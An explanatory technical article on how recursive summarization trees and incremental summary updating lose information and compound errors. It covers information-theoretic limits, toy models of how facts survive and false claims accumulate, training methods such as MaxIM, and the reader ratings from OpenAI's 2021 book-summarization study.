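# Information loss and error compounding in recursive summarization trees

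## How recursive summarization works and where it can go wrong

Recursive summarization condenses a text that is too long for a language model to read at once. A program cuts the text into chunks, the model summarizes each chunk, and the model then summarizes the summaries, repeating until one short summary covers the whole text. Researchers at OpenAI used the method on entire novels in 2021, and others have since used it on court files, screenplays and the working histories of AI agents. Each step discards most of its input by design, so a later step cannot recover what an earlier step dropped and usually cannot detect what an earlier step got wrong.

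### Why people cut up long texts, and still do

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens, to summarize novels. Their training books averaged more than 100,000 words. In *BooookScore* (2023), Chang, Goyal and colleagues faced the same mismatch when they used a version of GPT-4 with a window of about 8,000 tokens to summarize 100 newly published books averaging 190,000 tokens.

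Context windows have since grown longer than most books. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a window of a million tokens. People still build summaries of summaries, and some of their reasons are stronger than others.

Some material is longer than a million tokens or grows past that length. An AI agent that works for days fills any context window, so its developers resort to compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary so that the agent can continue.

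A model may also accept a long text without using all of it well. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* calls this "context rot" and attributes it to the usual architecture, in which every token relates to every other. A text of *n* tokens therefore has on the order of *n*² relationships, which makes the right piece of information harder to retrieve as the text grows. According to hamel.dev's *P6*, the company Chroma tested 18 models and found that performance fell significantly as inputs grew. Those models are from the GPT-4.1 generation, so the size of the effect may be out of date, but the problem probably remains. *LongNovel* (2026), a set of novel summaries for testing how well models detect errors, starts from the observation that long summaries still contain invented content even with context windows of 100,000 tokens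 or more.

Cost is a weaker reason for chunking than it seems, because chunking saves money only on very long texts or when a cheaper model does the lower levels. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and doubles the input price for any request above 272,000 tokens. If each level shrinks the text tenfold, recursive summarization costs roughly $16.65 per million tokens of source, including writing and rereading the intermediate summaries but excluding instructions and reasoning. For a 900,000-token archive, that is about $15, against $18 for a single reading. For a 200,000-token novel, which is below the surcharge threshold, chunking costs about $3.30, against $2 for a single reading.

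The intermediate summaries can also be useful in themselves because they describe the same text at several levels of detail. *DTCRS* (2026), which builds trees of summaries to help a model answer questions, found that the summaries helped significantly with questions that require combining scattered material. For yes-or-no questions and questions whose answer is a phrase in the text, the summaries didn't help and sometimes hurt performance. *NexusSum* (2025) reports that its chunk-and-compress method produced better screenplay summaries than long-context models did, judged by similarity to reference summaries.

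### The two procedures

Two procedures dominate, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still used both, with chunks of about 2,048 tokens.

Hierarchical merging produces a summarization tree. Each summarization step is a node. The leaves summarize stretches of source text, the nodes above them summarize groups of summaries, and the root writes the final summary. A node's height counts steps up from the leaves, so a leaf has height 0; its depth counts steps down from the root, so the root has depth 0. In outline:

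```
level = []
for chunk in split(source):                 # leaves, height 0
    earlier = latest summaries in level that fit the window
    level.append(summarize(chunk, context=earlier))

while level has more than one summary:      # height 1, 2, ...
    next_level = []
    for group in consecutive_groups(level):
        earlier = latest summaries in next_level that fit
        next_level.append(merge(group, context=earlier))
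    level = next_level

return the one summary left                 # the root's output
```

The lines about `earlier` provide context, since a passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense to a reader who has seen nothing before it. Wu and colleagues gave each node as many preceding summaries from the same level as the window could hold. They also tried supplying the preceding text itself, but that did worse because the window was too short for the model to benefit from it. Chang and colleagues supplied preceding summaries only at the merges, so their model still summarized each leaf without earlier context.

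The extra context is only a partial remedy. It covers only earlier text, so it cannot show which details in a leaf will become important later. It also consists of the model's own summaries, so a mistake can spread to neighbouring nodes as well as up to the parent.

Incremental updating has no tree. The model reads the chunks in order and keeps revising one running summary:

```
running = summarize(first chunk)
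for chunk in remaining chunks:
    running = update(running, chunk)
    if length(running) > limit:
        running = compress(running)
return running
```

The model reads each chunk with a summary of everything before it, which ought to help where one part of a story depends on another. The method has a separate compress step because Chang and colleagues found that the model, when told to update a summary, consistently added material and hardly ever removed any. Each step is more complicated, though, because the model has to decide what to take from the new chunk, what to drop from the old summary, and whether to rearrange the whole summary.

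### A worked example

A recursive summarizer might split a 200,000-token book into 100 chunks of 2,000 tokens, summarize each chunk in 200 tokens, and merge the summaries ten at a time. Each summary or merge step has a compression ratio (input length divided by output length) of 10 to 1.

| Height | Nodes | Input to each node | Output of each node | Text remaining |
| --- | ---: | --- | ---: | ---: |
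| 0 (leaves) | 100 | 2,000 tokens of the book | 200 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
| 1 | 10 | 2,000 tokens of summaries | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| 2 (root) | 1 | 2,000 tokens of summaries | 200 tokens | 200 tokens |

Three passes of 10-to-1 compression shrink the text by a factor of 1,000 and take 111 calls to the model. If the space in the root summary were divided evenly, each chunk would get two tokens. So nearly every chunk has to be left out of the final summary or absorbed into a more general statement, and the quality of the summary depends on which chunks are treated this way.

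In a summarization tree, a fact must be kept through three nodes whether it appears in chunk 1 or chunk 100. With incremental updating, a fact in chunk 1 must be kept through 99 updates and any compressions along the way, while a fact in chunk 100 enters at the last update.

Real trees are less regular. In the trees Wu and colleagues used, each leaf took in about 600 tokens and produced at most 128. A typical book had about 200 leaves, and the root was usually at height 3. Wu and colleagues aimed for a compression ratio between 5 and 10 at each step. They also noticed that moving only the boundaries between chunks changed the final summaries significantly, which matters when someone judges a method by a single tree per book.

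### Omission, hallucination and false link

Suppose a novel contains these two facts, some pages apart. In March the harbourmaster, Ines, closes the north pier because a crane has cracked. In April her brother Tomas loses his job at the fish market, which has gone bankrupt.

An omission is something in the source that the summary leaves out or leaves unexplained. For example, the summary "Ines closes the north pier" leaves out the cracked crane, so a reader may well wonder why she closed the pier.

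A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source does not support. An example is "Ines closes the north pier and resigns," because nobody resigns in the novel.

A false link is a hallucination that wrongly connects people, events or causes that appear in the source. For example, a summary might include the sentence "Tomas loses his job because Ines closes the north pier" when the book contains both events but no causal link between them.

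Omissions are hard to count. Chang and colleagues sorted the ones they found into missing details about a person or thing, missing details about an event, and missing reasons. For instance, when one summary introduced a mysterious man, an annotator asked who he was. But the annotators read only the summaries, not the books, so they could not notice when a summary left out a character entirely. The study measured whether a summary was coherent, meaning that its parts fit together, but not whether it was true to the book.

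*MaxIM* (2026) explains why training a model to keep useful information may not eliminate hallucinations. If the training rewards a running summary only for helping to predict a later answer, many different summaries would earn the same reward, including some that contain plausible text with no basis in the history being summarized. The training therefore needs some additional way to encourage faithfulness to the source.

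False links are difficult to catch because the names and events they connect all appear in the source. Most fall under two of the eight error types in *LongNovel*: relation hallucinations, which get the ties between characters wrong, and causal hallucinations, which join unrelated events, swap cause and effect, or give a real outcome the wrong reason. In *LongNovel*'s tests of models as error detectors, GPT-5.2-chat caught 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the cases where events appeared in the wrong order. Causal errors were also among the hardest for the models tested to detect.

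These errors can enter at any level of the tree, but the causes differ. Leaf summaries usually go wrong because they lack surrounding context. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a key fact is split across two chunks, neither leaf has all of it. Merges tend to go wrong because they place passages that were far apart in the book next to each other. If the summary of one chunk ends with Ines closing the pier and the next begins with Tomas out of work, a fluent sentence covering both can easily suggest that the first event caused the second. Mixing up characters and their relationships headed the list of faults that readers reported to Wu and colleagues, who suspected that joining summaries together made it worse.

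### Loss that no summary could avoid

Even a flawless 200-token summary at the root of the worked example would leave out almost the entire book. This loss is due to the length limit rather than the tree, since the book's author would also have to leave out almost everything in the same space.

Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, prove that there is a floor of this kind. They describe a summarizer by two numbers. Its rate *R* is the length of the summary as a fraction of the length of the text. Its distortion *D* is the average of some score for how badly the summaries misrepresent the texts. For any *D*, a summarizer whose summaries are a fixed fraction of the text's length must have a rate of at least

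R_S(D) = min (1/L̄) · I(S; T | ℓ(T)),

where the minimum runs over all ways of summarizing that keep the average distortion at *D* or below. *T* is the text, *S* the summary, ℓ(*T*) the text's length and L̄ the average length. *I* is mutual information: how much the summary reveals about which text it came from, once the length is known. The bound loosens slightly if summaries may also come out shorter than the limit.

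In their toy case, the only texts are 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, all equally likely, and a table fixes the penalty for each pairing of text and permitted summary. A summarizer allowed three letters can reach an average penalty of zero. On single texts, the lowest possible average is 0.25 with two letters and 0.75 with one, however skilled the summarizer.

Avoidable loss is what remains after subtracting the floor. It is what a summary lacks compared with the best summary of equal length by someone who read the whole source:

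total loss = loss in the best summary of that length + avoidable loss

A tree can cause avoidable loss even when every node summarizes its input well. Suppose a detective novel mentions a glove in chunk 4, and the solution in the last chapter depends on it. Nothing in that chunk's 2,000 tokens marks the glove as important, so a good leaf summary can reasonably omit it. A reader of the whole book would have used ten of the summary's 200 tokens to mention it. The root summary therefore includes the solution, which comes from the final chunks, without the clue that explains it.

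Avoidable loss is hard to measure because nobody has the best possible summary to compare against. To control for length, Wu and colleagues told the people comparing summaries to judge which one made better use of its length, so that brevity did not count as a fault. A summary by someone who has read the book usually stands in for the ideal reader's, but people disagree about what a summary should include. The mathematical version also needs a stand-in. To apply their bound to real news articles, Arda and Yener had to measure distortion as the distance between numerical representations of the text and the summary, which may not match what a reader would miss.

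### Faithful to the input, or to the source

Every node above the leaves summarizes text that a model wrote, so its summary can be faithful to its direct input or to the original source without being faithful to both.

Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a man asks the main character for her hand, and the chapter as a whole makes clear that he wants a dance. The model received only the passage at the leaf, and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. If the node above repeats the proposal, its summary is accurate to its input but false about the novel. A model trained on the novel might instead change the proposal back to a dance, which would be correct even though nothing in its input supports it.

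The verdict therefore depends on which standard the evaluator applies. The labelers in that study, whom OpenAI paid to write and judge summaries, compared each summary only with the node's direct input. By that standard, the merge that repeats the proposal is fully accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to judge each node against the part of the book it covered, and thought this might have helped with accumulating errors. They decided against it because context windows were short and it would have required more complicated software and harder work from the labelers.

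A more recent fix passes some of the source text up the tree. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, and they attach passages from the original document to the intermediate summaries. These passages either support the summaries as evidence during merging or replace them. On recent novels, with the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, two of the variants that replaced the summaries scored about ten points higher than other methods on an automatic measure of agreement with the source. Across all measures, the variant that scored best most often kept the summaries and added key sentences from the text as evidence. In both approaches, each level picks its passages from those that the level below passed on, so the upper levels never see a sentence that no leaf selected.

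OpenAI's researchers divided the task so that people could judge small steps, because judging the whole would have taken too long. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book, but only about four minutes to read a leaf's input and compare two summaries of it. Proposals for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks too large or too difficult for people to check directly, use the same approach. However, the final answer may be wrong even if every step passes inspection.

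## How losses and errors add up in theory

Every node above the leaves works without the source, and a basic result of information theory limits what lost information the tree can recover. That result doesn't give the rate at which facts disappear or mistakes accumulate, so modeling those processes requires simple models with assumed rates.

### What a later step cannot recover

The result is the data processing inequality. Let *A* be the answer to some question about a text, *X* the text, and *Z* a summary that a model wrote from *X* alone. Then

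I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X),

where *I* is again mutual information, now with the answer. In words, nobody can learn more about the answer from the summary than from the text. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies this to the stored memories of AI systems, where later questions often depend on details that seem minor at the time of writing, such as exact values, units, dates and rejected options.

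The inequality applies again at each step. If a model writes *Z*₂ from *Z*₁ alone and *Z*₃ from *Z*₂ alone, then

I(A; X) ≥ I(A; Z₁) ≥ I(A; Z₂) ≥ I(A; Z₃).

*ConCise* (2026), a method for answering questions over several rounds of document search, uses such a chain to argue that facts from early rounds decay steadily under repeated rewriting. The inequality rules out recovering lost information, but it doesn't make decay inevitable, because its signs allow equality. For example, a running summary that records the highest price in a ledger so far will still give the right price after a thousand updates. To avoid repeated rewriting, *ConCise* appends each conclusion to a list and never compresses it again, so the list grows with every round.

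*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang et al., 2026) makes the same point without information theory. Suppose a summarizer *C* condenses two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, to the same text, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂). A model given only the summary has identical input in both cases, so it cannot answer a question that depends on the difference. For example, Ines might close the pier in one version of the harbour novel because a crane has cracked, and in another because a storm is coming. If both versions shrink to "Ines closes the north pier," no higher node can recover the reason. Such pairs must exist whenever there are more possible texts than possible summaries.

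A model can still guess correctly from what it learned in training, as with the dance in *Pride and Prejudice*, but that information comes from outside the chain. The limit also disappears if a later step can consult the source. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compared pipelines in which only the first stage sees the original problem against pipelines in which later stages see it too. It found that the handoffs lowered accuracy by up to 40 points.

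The inequality also doesn't prove that a tree does worse than one long reading. A model that takes in 200,000 tokens at once may use them poorly, and *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) treats this as another lossy step, as if the model were working from a damaged copy of the text. A process that splits up the work may recover more than the single reading does, but never more than the full text contains.

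### How long a summary has to be

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, prove how long a summary must be for a model to answer later questions from it. They treat compaction as a message between two people. Alice has the whole history and sends Bob a message of limited length. Bob then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. The length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a target is the problem's one-way communication complexity. Tirmazi and colleagues show that the shortest summary that meets the same target has this same length, so known results about messages also apply to summaries.

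Suppose an agent records which software packages a project depends on, and a user later asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. A summary that always leads to the right answer needs roughly as many bits as the uncompressed record.

They also tested a deployed system, Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. The context held 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens. The instructions said that later questions would ask only whether a given address was on the list. The model wrote summaries of about 14,000 bits describing the kinds of addresses on the list. Using these summaries, it got 50.5% to 55.5% of its answers wrong across three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong.

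In this case, no summary of that length can have an error rate below about 26% for an arbitrary list, and a Bloom filter, a standard way of storing a set approximately, would get about a third of the answers wrong. So roughly half of the model's error was avoidable in principle. The test is harsh, since prose is a poor format for an arbitrary list, and a novel has far more structure that a summary can use.

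All of this concerns a single compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how error grows when an agent compacts repeatedly. They note that a single compaction is the most favourable case, because each later one works on the output of the one before, so their lower bounds on length also hold for summaries of summaries.

*MaxIM* gives an upper bound on the loss from incremental updating. Under certain assumptions about how the relevant facts change over time, if each update loses at most ε of the relevant information in its input, then *t* updates lose at most *t*ε. The true loss may be much lower. It can even be zero if the summary has room for everything relevant and the model can work out each new state from the previous one and the new text, as it can when tracking the highest price.

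### How many facts survive

Turning a ceiling into an estimate requires an assumption about how often a summarization step keeps a fact. The rates below are invented for illustration.

Suppose each node keeps an important fact with probability 80%, independently of what happened before. In the example with 100 chunks, every fact passes through three nodes, so about 51% of the facts (0.8³) reach the final summary. For incremental updating, suppose a fact already in the running summary survives each later update with probability 99%. A fact from chunk *i* then goes through 100 − *i* later updates.

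| Where the fact appears | Tree, 80% kept per pass | Updating, 99% kept per update | Updating, 98% kept per update |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Chunk 1 | 51% | 37% | 14% |
| Chunk 50 | 51% | 61% | 36% |
| Chunk 100 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all chunks | 51% | 63% | 43% |

The columns for updating leave out the step that first brings a fact into the running summary. If that step also keeps 80%, the average at 99% per update falls to 51%, the same as for the tree, but the tree's losses are spread evenly through the book, while updating loses mostly facts from the beginning. Updating is also very sensitive to its rate. At 98% per update, 14% of the facts in chunk 1 survive, compared with 37% at 99%, although someone checking a single update would struggle to tell the two rates apart.

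Because summaries have limited length, such rates can hold only for a few dozen facts. If stating a fact takes ten tokens, a 200-token summary holds 20. Suppose each of the 100 chunks contains one important fact. Each leaf has room for its own fact, and each node at height 1 has room for the ten it receives, but the root receives 100 and has to drop 80. A running summary of 200 tokens has the same limit. A fact's chance of survival therefore depends on how many other facts need the space, and in a tree that number can be highest at the top.

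He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, builds this crowding into a model. A node that receives *b* items keeps each one with probability r(b), so on average it passes on b·r(b) of them. If r(b) is exactly 1/*b*, every tree delivers one item on average, whatever its size or shape. He then assumes that r(b) = C·b^(−δ), where *C* is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone and δ measures how quickly crowding lowers that chance. A tree with *k* levels of merging over *N* items then delivers, on average,

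C^k · N^(1−δ)

items. The shape of the tree affects only the factor C^k. Smaller merges are less crowded, but each item has to pass through more of them, and under this assumption the two effects cancel. What remains is an extra loss for every level, so the flattest possible tree keeps the most. He estimates *C* at 0.571 from the records of AI research agents, a figure that also counts as lost any item the agent had no use for.

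The weakest assumption in these models, as He acknowledges, is that each item is lost independently, since real summarizers drop related items together. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) planted ten facts in a coding agent's conversation, and the first compaction removed all ten. If each fact had an independent 50% chance of surviving, all ten would be lost about once in a thousand tries.

The rate of loss can also change over time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks one line about a person's favourite skincare brand in a summary that a model kept rewriting. In session 8 the line was 40% of the way through the summary. It survived every update for the next 22 sessions, but by session 30 the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the line was 93% of the way through. The line then had almost no chance of surviving, because each of the next five rewrites ran over the word limit and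 the program cut the excess from the end. The line disappeared. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) makes the more general point that loss depends on how the cutting rule interacts with the shape of the data.

If facts tend to survive or vanish together, the average in the table stays the same, but the result for any one book becomes much less predictable. If some facts are more likely to survive than others, the average changes. Suppose half of the facts survive every update and the other half survive each one with probability 98%. The first update still keeps 99% of the facts on average. After 99 updates, 57% of the facts from chunk 1 remain, compared with 37% if every fact had a 99% chance of surviving each update, because the average loss rate falls as the more vulnerable facts disappear. Extrapolating from the loss in one update may therefore overestimate the total loss.

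Repetition also helps facts survive. Suppose a fact appears in three chunks under three different nodes at height 1. At 80% survival per pass, at least one copy has a 95% chance of reaching the root, and the fact has a 76% chance of appearing in the final summary, compared with 51% for a fact that appears once. This is why a summary of a novel is likely to keep the main characters but may lose a clue that appears only once.

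### How false statements accumulate

False statements need a slightly different model, because every node can create new ones. Suppose each node adds *e* false claims on average, each node above the leaves merges *b* summaries, and a false claim in any of those summaries survives the merge with probability *s*. The root adds *e* false claims of its own. Its *b* children add *be* between them, and *bse* of those survive the last merge. There are *b*² nodes two steps below the root, and their false claims have to survive two merges, so they contribute (bs)²e. For a tree of height *h*, the expected number of false claims in the final summary is

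e · Σ (bs)^k, summed over k = 0, 1, …, h.

The outcome depends on the product *bs*. If every child summary contains one false claim, *bs* of those claims survive into the merged summary. The totals below are illustrative and assume ten children per node and one new false claim for every five nodes (*e* = 0.2).

| Chance a false claim survives a merge (*s*) | *bs* | Height 2 | Height 4 | As the tree grows taller |
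| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.39 | Levels off at 0.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Adds 0.2 per level |
| 50% | 5 | 6.2 | 156 | Grows about fivefold per level |

When *bs* is below 1, errors contribute less to the total the further down the tree they occur. When it equals 1, every level contributes equally, and when it is above 1, errors at the leaves dominate the total.

The figure of 156 is impossible in practice, because a 200-token summary holds only about 20 claims of ten tokens each, true or false. A node that merges ten such summaries into one of the same length can keep about a tenth of their claims. If the model is as likely to keep a false claim as a true one, *s* is about 0.1 and *bs* is about 1. The number of false claims then grows linearly with the depth of the tree. This growth is slow, because a book ten times as long adds only one level.

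*bs* can exceed 1 only if merges keep false claims more often than true ones or summaries get longer towards the root. Both can happen. A merge is more likely to keep a marriage proposal than an invitation to dance, because the proposal is more striking. In the trees that Wu and colleagues used, the length limit rose from 128 tokens at the leaves to 192 at height 1 and 384 above that. Longer summaries also have room for more true claims, so the number of false claims can multiply while their share of the text rises only gradually. Merges may also push *bs* below 1 if the model drops claims that conflict with neighbouring summaries.

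The model treats *e* as the same at every height, which is doubtful. Wu and colleagues trained their summarizer to merge summaries written by other versions of it. In use, it merged its own summaries, which differed from the training summaries, especially higher up the tree. They did not measure how much harm this did.

One false claim can also lead to others. For example, a model that has read a false claim about an engagement may use it to explain a quarrel ten chapters later. If each false claim in a merge's input leads to *g* new ones on average, the relevant product becomes b(s + g), so errors can multiply even when merges discard most of the old ones.

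With incremental updating, each step uses only one earlier summary, so *b* is 1. If *u* is the chance that a false claim survives an update, the expected total is e(1 + u + u² + …), which cannot exceed e/(1 − u). At *u* = 0.99, the expected total after 100 chunks is about 63 times what one step adds, compared with three times in a tree of height 2 where *bs* is 1. An update probably adds fewer false claims than a merge, since most of its text carries over from the previous version, and the length limit caps the total here too. However, a high survival rate preserves mistakes from chunk 1 as well as facts.

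He views trees more favourably, arguing that depth shields the root from errors. If each item the root reads is wrong with probability ε, a root that reads *N* findings directly has a (1 − ε)^N chance of reading nothing false. The root of a tree with *k* levels reads only N^(1/k) summaries. For 100 findings and an ε of 2%, the chance is 13% with one level and 82% with two. However, the calculation assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding. If errors pass up through merges, much of the advantage disappears.

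### Details that matter only later, or only together

The models above treat a detail's survival as random, but a summarizer keeps what looks important in the text it has. The 80% chance of getting through a leaf therefore doesn't apply to the glove in chunk 4 of the detective novel, which may have almost no chance. Wu and colleagues raise this problem in discussing mystery books.

Incremental updating doesn't help here. The update that reads chunk 4 also has a summary of chunks 1 to 3, but that summary reveals no more about the last chapter than chunk 4 does. Chai and colleagues describe compaction in general as an early decision about what will be relevant later. Longer summaries make a wrong decision less likely, but they use up the space that compaction was supposed to save. Once the glove is missing from the summary, the only reliable way to recover it is to reread the source after the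 solution is known.

Wu and colleagues also describe a theme that no single passage reveals. A novel may build up a central feeling, such as love or resentment, through many small details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Suppose 30 of the 100 chunks each contain one such hint, and each hint has a 5% chance of reaching its leaf summary. There is a 79% chance that at least one does, but on average only 1.5 do, and one or two isolated hints are too few for the nodes above to detect a theme. If the leaf summaries omit every hint, the number of hints in the book makes no difference.

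As with the glove, the loss comes from dividing the task, and neither a stronger model at the leaves nor a more careful merge would remove it. Prompting the model at each leaf to look for signs of resentment would help, but only if someone knew in advance that resentment mattered. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn where to divide a book instead of following a fixed rule, but they doubt that this would solve the problem of scattered hints.

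### Rewarding usefulness and faithfulness

Another approach is to train the summarizer on what later proves useful. *MaxIM* does this for incremental updating. During training, a second model scores each running summary by how much it helps predict the later answers, so the summarizer can learn which kinds of detail tend to matter.

A lemma in *MaxIM* makes precise why this reward alone permits invention. Split a summary into the facts that bear on the answer and a plausible story that the model made up from those facts. Then

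H(Y | facts, invention) = H(Y | facts),

where *Y* is the answer and *H* is the uncertainty that remains about it. The invention costs nothing, and a language model with space to fill tends to fill it with fluent text.

The remedy, which *MaxIM* calls recursive consistency, adds a reward for mutual information between the new summary and its direct input, which consists of the previous summary and the newly read text. The second model estimates the probability of each token in the summary with and without that input. A supported statement is more probable with the input, so it increases the reward, while an invented one is no more probable and either adds nothing or reduces the reward.

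The researchers tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the summarizer. It read 338 scientific papers in 500-token chunks, about 25 chunks per paper, while keeping a summary of at most 500 tokens. A model then answered five multiple-choice questions about each paper using only the final summary. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a third of a point, and declining to answer scored zero. In a second test, the summarizer tracked a simulated user's goals and preferences through 500 conversations. GPT-4.1 checked the claims in the final summaries against the source.

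| Training | Score on papers | Contradicted claims, papers | Contradicted claims, conversations |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None, instructions only | 31.3% | 0.50% | 11.04% |
| Reward for the final task only | 54.4% | 0.65% | 7.04% |
| Task and usefulness, no consistency | 51.5% | 0.56% | 6.48% |
| Task, usefulness and consistency | 66.4% | 1.06% | 4.27% |

The full method kept more of the important information. On a separate set of questions about chunks 3 to 7, whose content had to be retained through 13 to 22 further updates, it scored 48.6%, versus 17.4% for the untrained model. Summary length still mattered a great deal, since the untrained model reached 64.3% on the main test when its summary could run to 2,000 tokens.

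The evidence on fabrication is mixed. In conversations, where the model has to infer what a user wants, adding the consistency reward cut contradicted claims by about a third. The lemma proves that a reward for usefulness does not rule out fabrication, but on papers the summarizer without the consistency reward hardly contradicted its source, and the full method did so slightly more often.

Two other training methods did badly. One trained the model on whichever of eight candidate updates scored best at that moment. It reached only 29.1% on papers, lower than with no training. This fits another proof in *MaxIM* that filling the summary with the best material from the current chunk can leave no room for material from later chunks. The other method trained the model to imitate summaries written by a stronger model. It scored 38.8%, but the source contradicted 11.6% of its claims, which *MaxIM*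 attributes to errors compounding over about 25 updates.

By definition, recursive consistency compares each summary with the previous summary and the new text, not with everything the model has read. A false claim already in the previous summary therefore counts as supported, and the reward encourages the model to keep it. In terms of the sum above, the method can lower *e*, the rate at which updates add false claims, but it does not lower *u*, the chance that an old one survives.

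## Readers' ratings of whole-book summaries in OpenAI's 2021 study

The models above use assumed rates. The first large test of real trees was OpenAI's 2021 project on novels, in which people who had read a whole book rated the summary at the root. The summarizer was a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, so the scores are outdated, but the comparisons between levels of the tree are less so.

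### How OpenAI trained the summarizer

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They first tried separate models for the leaves and the merges, but using the same model at every height worked better.

The model first learned to imitate summaries written by labelers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers picked the better of two summaries of the same text, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The summarizer was then trained to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Comparing summaries took about a third as long as writing them and improved the model more. A small model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better at the leaves than one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

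Wu and colleagues trained the model from the bottom of the tree up, because the early leaf summaries were too poor to be worth merging. They began with the first leaves of each book, usually 10 to 13 chunks. Once those summaries looked reasonable, they added the node that merges them and called this group the first subtree. Later, they trained on nodes from the whole tree. They had no fixed rule for when to move on, and did so when the model seemed good enough. To produce the input for a merge, they ran the best model they had on everything below that node.

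Training rewarded the model for each node separately. A leaf summary's reward depended on how well it summarized its own chunk, regardless of whether it later helped or misled the root. The model therefore had no incentive to keep the detective novel's glove for the sake of a node higher up. *MaxIM* later tried to supply that kind of incentive.

This design used the labelers' time efficiently. In the hours they took to produce about 100,000 summaries and comparisons, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

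### What people who had read the books thought

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were published too late to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of two model summaries of the same book was better.

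In OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the average human summary scored about 6. The best model's average was well below that, though over 5% of its summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Reinforcement learning still helped a great deal at the larger model size. The version trained only to imitate people could fail badly. One of its summaries of *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who survives a plane crash, scored 1 and repeated the same sentence about his fame over and over.

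Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries from any single kind of step. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because a whole-book summary's rating reflects errors from every level beneath it.

Compounding would produce this drop in ratings, but there are other possible explanations. Labelers compared the output of each step with its direct input, but compared the finished summary with the book. Ratings could therefore drop at the end even if merging added no errors, because labelers could now notice errors from earlier steps.

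The length limit causes a similar difficulty. Each summarization step makes its text five to ten times shorter, but the finished summary is hundreds of times shorter than the book, so even a perfect summary would leave out much that a reader of the book remembers.

The length limit alone cannot explain the model's low ratings, because the human summaries were also only a few hundred words long and scored about 6. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the human summaries were longer than the model's in all five examples that the paper prints, and more than twice as long in one. Labelers were supposed to take length into account when judging each summary, but that is hard to do. The gap between the human and model ratings also combines the damage done by the summarization tree with the model's weaker reading and writing. Separating the two would have required the same model to read a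 whole book at once, which GPT-3 could not do.

The step ratings may also have come from easier books. Labelers gave many of these ratings while comparing summaries for training, and the training books were already in GPT-3's training data.

Differences between kinds of book give more specific evidence that the tree harmed the summaries. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and they ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by the average rating of the model's summaries. *Caste*, the only one that labelers considered not to be a narrative at all, ranked 2nd. A chapter of nonfiction often makes sense without the rest of the book, whereas a chapter of a novel usually depends on what came before and sometimes on what comes after. The ranking is therefore what one would expect if dividing the text did much of the harm. But six books is a small sample, and the plots and dialogue of novels may be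 harder for a model to summarize even when the text isn't divided.

Labelers' most common complaint was that the summaries confused characters. The next most common was that they missed the essence of a book and offered disconnected, unimportant details. Labelers also found that the model seldom generalized from particular events to a character's state of mind or to a longer development, and that it handled flashbacks and changes of scene poorly. The summaries favoured earlier material, a bias that the simple tree model in the previous section does not include. The bias may arise because much of the training used only the openings of books, but Wu and colleagues do not test this.

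### How much the last merge loses

One experiment comes closer to measuring a single level. NarrativeQA is a set of questions about books and film scripts, with answers taken from Wikipedia's plot summaries. Wu and colleagues had a separate question-answering model, UnifiedQA, answer these questions using only the tree's summaries. The model was given the root summary in one condition and, in another, all the depth-1 summaries joined together, which are the summaries that are merged to form the root.

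The main score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. METEOR also measures overlap, and higher is better on both.

| Summaries supplied | Summarizer | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Depth 1 | 175 billion parameters, trained on the full tree | 21.03 | 10.52 |
| Root | 175 billion parameters, trained on the full tree | 18.47 | 9.04 |
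| Depth 1 | 175 billion parameters, trained on the first subtree | 21.55 | 10.58 |
| Depth 1 | 6 billion parameters, trained on the full tree | 17.01 | 8.53 |

The last merge lowered the ROUGE-L score by about 2.6 points, or 12%. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the merge also made the text much shorter. On another set of books, the joined depth-1 summaries averaged 719 tokens, while summaries near the root were typically closer to 192. The 12% drop also doesn't measure the share of information lost, because UnifiedQA gets some answers right with no text at all.

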